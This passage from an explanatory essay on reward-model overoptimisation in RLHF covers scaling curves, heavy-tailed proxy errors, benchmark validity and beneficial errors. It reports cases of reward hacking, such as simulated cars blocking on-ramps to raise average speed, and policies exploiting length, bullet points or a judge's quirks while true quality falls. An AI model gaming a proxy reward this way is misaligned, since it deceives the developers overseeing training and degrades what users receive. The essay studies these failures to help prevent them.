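The predictive correction Q is correct in every row because it already accounts for the error in high proxy scores. R was the better correction for a policy that had improved for reasons unrelated to the proxy, but its estimates are too high when responses are selected for high proxy scores.

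Reinforcement learning has the same effect in theory. With a penalty β of 4, ideal training on the invented proxy raises the average proxy score from 5 to 5.45. Inverting the line gives a quality of 5.75, but the true average is 5.6, so again four fifths of the apparent gain is real. A reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response, so training can reinforce the error as consistently as the quality.

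When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so selecting for a high proxy score does not lower expected quality. If the gold score falls during training, something else must be causing it.

### Errors that can make quality fall

The proxy may occasionally make enormous errors. Its errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

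For example, suppose the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises the average proxy score by about 1.5 points, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats (the unit when KL uses natural logarithms). Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, making errors above 1,000 that common would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

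A KL penalty does little to protect against heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing it with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which limits how much extreme scores can influence the policy.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to have heavy-tailed error. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 responses by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the base policy. They couldn't search every sequence, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of light-tailed error.

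Even when the proxy's error has light tails, stricter selection can lower quality if the size of the error depends on quality. In a variant of an example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy scores responses perfectly if their true quality is below 3 or above 7, and gives those in between an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 4. True quality has its usual mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2. A developer who keeps responses scoring above 7 gets an average quality of 6.5. Raising the cut-off to 9 lowers the average to 6.1, and raising it to 13 lowers it to 5.6, because nearly all the responses that pass are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at the overall average, but at extreme cut-offs the average climbs back towards 7, the top of the noisy range.) The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, so a test for fixed or proportional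 bias would not detect the problem.

The other likely cause is that the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the agreement study. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually pass the point where longer answers are better.

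More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and training finds the approximation that best fits the starting policy's responses. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would fit better, but even unlimited comparisons of the old responses wouldn't produce it.

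### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

In the classic 2022 experiment on this question, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of the smaller proxies described earlier, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The score from the 6-billion-parameter gold model rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold score well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

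best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and β is unrelated to the training penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 0.80, at about n = 147. The gain then falls slowly, to 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.53 at n = 60,000, because d grows so slowly with n.

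The pattern is much less consistent on individual prompts. For example, when a 12-million-parameter proxy was used to select answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently made errors too.

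Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher peak gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had an effect like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

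KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to achieve the same gain. The curves look more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view by elimination. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they think the errors in the 2022 experiment depended on quality, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models may instead have had heavier tails than theirs.

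### How far preference data can take a policy

A developer would like to know before training how far the policy can safely move. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how this depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, proposed one in September 2026. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, no policy can gain more than:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

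Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the maximum KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms come from separate limits. First, a policy within K of the starting policy can't gain more than σ√(2K). For best-of-16, this bound is 1.92 standard deviations, not far above the 1.77 that a perfect proxy would achieve. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones.

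K should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies increasing K by only about 0.69 nats. The law doesn't give the starting value, because p is a theoretical quantity that developers can't easily measure.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. They then fitted a straight line to those peaks, using four different functions of M. These are the values of R² for the smallest proxy:

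| Peak gain grows with | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't separate √(log M) from log M for this proxy, which is unsurprising because each fit has ten points and the two functions are nearly linear in each other over this range. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fits the larger proxies better than log M does, and its R² was 0.97 to 0.99 across all three sizes. With noisy labels, which the researchers tried only on the two smaller proxies, its R² was about 0.95 to 0.96.

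The good fit supports the part of the law about data but doesn't test the advice about K, because the researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer usually can't do. They also only selected or reweighted existing responses, and trained no policy. Their proof covers the possible gain but not the fall, because its proxy gives each response its expected gold reward, like Q. Optimising that proxy further makes the gain level off instead of dropping.

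### What a correlation under the starting policy guarantees

A proxy that is accurate on ordinary responses can be inaccurate on responses optimised to score highly on it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking with this in mind. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the outputs of a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

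In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator try to reduce everyone's commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for this under normal human driving. But the cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain. With σ_T and σ_P as the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy:

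true gain / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence, another measure of distance between policies, penalises responses that were very unlikely under the base policy much more heavily than KL does. For best-of-n, it equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

The invented proxy has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. For best-of-16, χ² is 7.26 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.25 points, while the actual gain is 3.16. For best-of-64, χ² is 31.3 and the lower bound falls below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out harm, even though the actual gain rises to about 4.2. The bound is far below the actual gain because it must hold for every proxy with the same correlation, including those whose errors are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours.

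A high r therefore guarantees a gain in true reward only for small changes to the policy, and sometimes not even then. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy would improve both rewards but the lower limit never rises above zero. The definition also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount on responses that the base policy almost never produces.

In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Either penalty prevented the drop, but these results use the best penalty strength for each, and choosing that strength requires the true reward.

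### Measuring agreement again on the trained policy

A correlation measured on the starting policy's responses can't establish how well the proxy will agree with gold judgments as the policy changes, so the developer has to collect new gold scores during training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for outputs with unusually high rewards that independent checks don't support.

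The sample should include plenty of high-scoring responses, because the original study will have had few. In the invented example:

| Proxy score | Starting policy's responses | Best-of-16 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 77% | 2% |
| 6 to 7 | 16% | 31% |
| 7 to 8 | 6% | 49% |
| Above 8 | 1% | 18% |

An agreement study of 100 ordinary responses would contain about seven with scores above 7, the range that includes two thirds of the winners.

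The developer can divide the current policy's responses into bands by proxy score, draw a random sample from each band, and have people rate the sampled responses. She can then compare each band's average gold score with the average predicted from the original study for those proxy scores. In the invented example, Q gives this prediction, so the expected average gold score for responses with a proxy score of 7.5 is 8.33.

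This comparison works because selecting responses only by proxy score changes how many there are at each score, but not how good they are at that score. If the average gold rating at a proxy score of 7.5 drops to 6.5, selection on noise can't be the reason. Either the policy is producing a different kind of response or the mix of prompts has changed. Using the same prompts as the original study rules out a change in prompts. Fifty ratings per band would give an interval of about ±0.37, which is narrow enough to detect a drop of that size.

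Correlation is much less useful for outputs selected for a high proxy score. The invented proxy's correlation with the gold standard falls from 0.80 to 0.59 among best-of-16 winners only because their scores have a narrower spread. The developer also shouldn't fit a new bias line to the high-scoring bands alone, because sorting by one of the two scores distorts the slope in Deming regression.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured agreement throughout a training run. Their reward model estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct. They trained a small Qwen model on those estimates for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key not used in training. Calibration error, the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers across ten score bands, was 0.074 for their reward model and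 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable during training.

But when the two researchers trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, while 17% were right. Developers should therefore check agreement separately on hard and easy prompts, as well as by score band. The researchers work for the company that built the reward model. Their run was also short, at 100 steps, so the stability may not last under heavier optimisation.

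If the gold averages have dropped, the developer can stop at an earlier checkpoint or retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. This assumes that every stage has the same coefficients, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. Splitting the distance leaves α unchanged, so selection on noise would still reduce the gold score by as much if the new reward models were of the same quality.

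Ackermann and colleagues propose a method that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write one response in a pair and three times as likely to write the other, that pair gets six times the weight. In their tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this led to better policies than standard training did. However, the weights become erratic as the policy moves further from its starting point, and reweighting can't show how people would judge kinds of responses that are missing from the old data.

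## Does agreement on a test set predict the result of training?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually choose between reward models by first testing them on a fixed set of responses. The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Some benchmarks instead require the preferred response to outscore several rejected ones. With three rejected responses, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

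Ranking accuracy is popular because it needs only preference labels. As Shang and colleagues explain, it requires knowing which response is better, but not the gold reward of either one. The reward model and the raters also don't need to use the same scale.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size or cause of a mistake. Suppose two reward models each get 20 of 100 pairs wrong. The first makes scattered mistakes, while the second goes wrong whenever the worse response flatters the user. Both are 80% accurate, but a policy trained on the second can raise its reward just by flattering the user.

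Noise in the labels lowers measured accuracy, just as it lowers correlation. The invented proxy agrees with one human rater on 80% of pairs, but it ranks 85% of them correctly by true quality.

### The first tests against trained policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of proxy and gold standard. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. They also optimised a policy on the proxy and compared its gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising on the gold standard.

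The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain that survived was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, because proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. The test was also favourable to accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed only in how many random labels they had learned from, while those used in practice also differ in which errors they make.

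They worked out what accuracy should predict if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected share of a high-scoring response's lead that is real would then be:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of the lead is real, and 85% would mean four fifths, as in the invented example. Some of the actual proxies were far from this curve. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stricter, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Some of those proxies were about as accurate as ones tested against the first gold standard, so something other than independent noise must have affected the results.

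The choice of test pairs also mattered. The most informative pairs contrasted a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further and so depends more on how well the proxy scores good responses. Best-of-n results in maths correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but at only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, the correlation for maths prompts was only 0.15.

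Other statistics were not much better predictors. With five responses per prompt, accuracy and Pearson's coefficient between the proxy and gold scores each had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the best-of-n results. Calibration error had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the best-of-n results and 0.06 with the PPO results.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine public reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring response became the preferred one and a randomly ranked response became the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred response in each pair. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models.

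The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, so the highest-scoring policy would be expected to beat the lowest in about 56% of comparisons. The untrained model scored 1178. Training with four of the reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), produced no improvement over that score.

Frick and colleagues compared these results with 12 metrics measured in 12 domains. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. The metrics based on Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations had almost no relationship with the votes, but they were coarser, measuring whether the reward model and people ranked 20 language models in the same order. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

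The new benchmark's overall correlation with the votes was 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories correlated slightly better than its average accuracy, at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which is plausible. However, with nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and domain, and the highest of so many correlations is usually partly luck. The training method limits what the result can show, because the reward models scored the responses only once, before training, and the policy couldn't keep finding new ways to raise its score.

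### Better test pairs

The 2024 results left open whether ranking accuracy was a poor measure or the benchmarks had used poor pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the pairs were a large part of the problem, at least in mathematics, where an answer key can serve as the gold standard.

They ran best-of-n with 14 public reward models, for n up to 1,024, and compared the proxy-score and gold-score curves. Their measure of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve, so it is zero if the curves coincide. Measuring it takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model. They therefore looked for a cheaper test that would predict it, and tried 16 designs. These are the values of r² for six of them, with one of the two policies they used:

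| Preferred solutions | Rejected solutions | r² with overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
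| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is RewardBench's design for maths. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) because people skip steps, while the rejected solutions tended to be long. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short solutions, which doesn't help it pick the right answer from 1,024 solutions by the same policy. The style variations failed because three rewordings of one wrong answer contain the same mistake, so they test little more than one version does.

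The designs that best predicted overoptimisation were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design predicted PPO results with an r² of 0.83, while another had an r² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimisation but only 0.74 for PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. With at most 14 reward models, though, the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be chance. A simpler explanation is that they measured overoptimisation with best-of-n, and PPO uses the scores differently.

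Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2* as a successor to RewardBench, and wrote that progress in evaluation had not brought matching progress in the tasks reward models are for. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Align* that RewardBench 2 scores tracked best-of-n results well but often failed to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that *Personalized RewardBench* predicted both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences did. Both responses in each pair are competent, but the rejected one doesn't address what a particular user cares about. The researchers also scored the policies' outputs on those same personal criteria, which accounts for part of the improvement. The result is still a good reason to write test pairs around the qualities a developer wants from the trained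 policy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer proxies are generative reward models, which write a verdict on two responses, often after explaining their reasoning, instead of returning a number. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks, including PPE, the human preferences that Frick and colleagues collected.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
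| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with a faulty rationale | 40.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have almost identical accuracies. When Lai and colleagues used each to provide the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose in both runs.

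They blame what they call spurious correctness, where the reward model reaches the right judgment for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on these judgments may learn to write bullet points.

To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each pair and then check whether the reward model's explanation gave the same decisive reasons. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both the right verdict and a matching rationale. The score is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 (0.741 × (1 − 0.400)) and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

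They then correlated accuracy and fidelity with the average results of the trained policies. The bottom two rows of this table are calculated from their published scores and cover only the six reward models whose training results they list in full, which leaves out RRM-32B.

| Correlation with training results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all reward models | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
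| Fidelity, all reward models | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, six listed models | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, six listed models | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is the better predictor in every column, but most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.95 seems to come from RRM-32B. Developers want to foresee failures like its collapse, so it shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier, but it is only one case. There is also a small exception to the pattern within the six. Further training on verdicts alone lowered the fidelity of Qwen3-14B from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with the resulting reward model did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

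The explanation is more convincing because Lai and colleagues also tested it by training reward models to give both the right verdict and a matching rationale. With a 14-billion-parameter reward model, this raised the policy's average score to 61.7, compared with 59.4 after training on verdicts alone. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 59.7 and 57.6.

Fidelity depends on the reference rationales, though. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several good reasons for the same verdict on a pair of responses, and a reward model loses credit if the reason it cites differs from Gemini's. They think this is rare because strong models usually match the references.

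### Fixed pairs and evolving outputs

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) directly compares accuracy on a fixed test set with usefulness during training. The task was creative writing. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two human-written stories got more votes on Reddit. It predicted correctly 79% of the time. This model then labelled the story pairs used to train smaller judges. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and "Answer-Only" judges gave the verdict immediately.

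The Thinking judges agreed with the gold model on held-out human stories more often than the Answer-Only judges did, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of judge by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge labels them. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head matchups.

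More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One Thinking judge matched 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 300-step version was worse.

One run shows how far the two scores can separate. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from its own Thinking judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

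Raychev and colleagues distinguish agreement on pairs of human stories from agreement on the pairs that a changing policy writes. Even on the policy's own pairs, two judges with the same error rate could affect training differently, because a wrong label reverses a pair's effect on the policy, and some pairs have much larger effects than others. The judges also evaluated each pair in both orders, and training discarded pairs with contradictory verdicts, so the policy could train on different pairs depending on the judge.

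This is only a possible explanation, because the surviving records aren't enough to reliably calculate how often each judge agreed with the gold model on the policy's stories. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the result can't establish that reasoning itself caused the problem.

An even bigger worry is that the gold standard was itself an Answer-Only model, so it may have shared preferences with the Answer-Only judges but not with the Thinking judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highly rated Answer-Only policy began with the same line. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42, close to an even split. The study is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict the gold model's later ratings, but much weaker evidence that Answer-Only judges produce better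 stories.

### Errors that help training

In April 2026, Shang and colleagues proved that an error in the proxy can make the gold reward rise faster than it would in training on the gold reward itself. All the measures so far penalize such errors.

Their main case is a mediocre response that the policy is already likely to write. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and many bad ones have −1. The policy starts with a 1% chance of writing the best response, a 29% chance of the mediocre one and a 70% chance of a bad one. Its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.8 − 0.70 = −0.458.

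In the simple setting of the proof, each response has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training pushes that number at a rate equal to the response's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the policy's average:

| | Best response | Mediocre response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 29% |
| Push with correct rewards | 0.01 × 1.458 = 0.015 | 0.29 × 1.258 = 0.365 |
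| Push if the proxy gives the mediocre response −1 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 | 0.29 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

With correct rewards, training reinforces the mediocre response 25 times as strongly as the best one, only because the policy writes it more often. The mediocre response soon dominates, and the best response becomes even rarer. By then the policy's average reward is about 0.8, so the best response is only 0.2 above average and training nearly stalls. With the wrong reward, the mediocre response never comes to dominate, and the best one gains probability from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

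They sort errors by their effect on training:

- **Harmful errors** include a top score for a bad response, which training then reinforces. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the policy often writes it, because the policy may get stuck there.
- **Benign errors** have little effect. One kind is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, because training suppresses the response anyway (unless it was the best one). Another is a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes.
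- **Beneficial errors** include the low score for the mediocre response above.

The guarantee for rare responses covers only a limited amount of training. For it to cover longer training, the response's probability has to be exponentially smaller. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a policy eventually finding and exploiting a rare error.

The proof about mediocre responses also assumes a single prompt and responses that share no features. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, so the mediocre response may not be an obstacle.

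Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model. They trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only for satisfying both could teach it both. But in some other cases, half marks worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

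They also used the theory to modify ranking accuracy. In their harm-aware version, a wrong ordering doesn't count as a mistake if every rejected response still scores below the policy's average. For example, if the average is 5 and the reward model gives the preferred response a 3 and the rejected one a 4, the ordering is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version.

To test it, they trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain was still below 0.4, and negative in some settings. Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO therefore seems too high for real reward models, which differ in more than the amount of noise.

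### A goal or a forecast?

Beneficial errors are a serious objection to using agreement to predict the result of training. In the example above, a proxy with perfect agreement trains the policy more slowly than a proxy that gives a decent response the lowest possible score.

Cases where a proxy's error helps training are a much weaker objection to agreement as a goal, because the same error can do harm in another use. Suppose a developer applies best-of-4 to the starting policy instead of training it. The four responses include the best one 4% of the time. In another 72% of cases, they include the mediocre response but not the best one. The gold standard would then pick the mediocre response, but the faulty proxy can't distinguish it from the bad ones. Selecting with the gold standard gives an average reward of 0.38, while selecting with the proxy gives −0.41. The error also doesn't help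 training if the policy starts out more likely to write the best response than the mediocre one.

A developer with accurate scores can lower the mediocre ones before training and restore them for other uses. A developer whose proxy makes errors that happen to help training doesn't know which errors those are. This is a reason to measure agreement first and then adjust the reward deliberately.

Frick and colleagues hold that, in principle, only the trained policy's performance matters. This seems right if the proxy's sole purpose is to train that policy. But testing this way requires a training run for each reward model, and the result may not hold for another starting policy or algorithm. Wen and colleagues add that if the trained policy is bad, its performance doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimiser is the cause.

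Ranking accuracy is the easier alternative, and it remains useful for rejecting reward models that can't order the relevant responses at all. The evidence for using it to choose among good models is poor, especially when the test pairs come from a public benchmark. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set did.

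None of these studies tested limits of agreement or a fitted bias line as a predictor of training. Kim and colleagues' measure of overoptimisation comes closest, because it compares the size of the proxy and gold scores on selected responses. Its r² with PPO results was above 0.7, which is encouraging, but the result comes from mathematics, where the gold score is very easy to check.

Testing the trained policy still requires measuring agreement, because something has to judge the policy's outputs. Raychev and colleagues' gold model had matched Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had compared its ratings with people's judgments of the stories it later rated highly.
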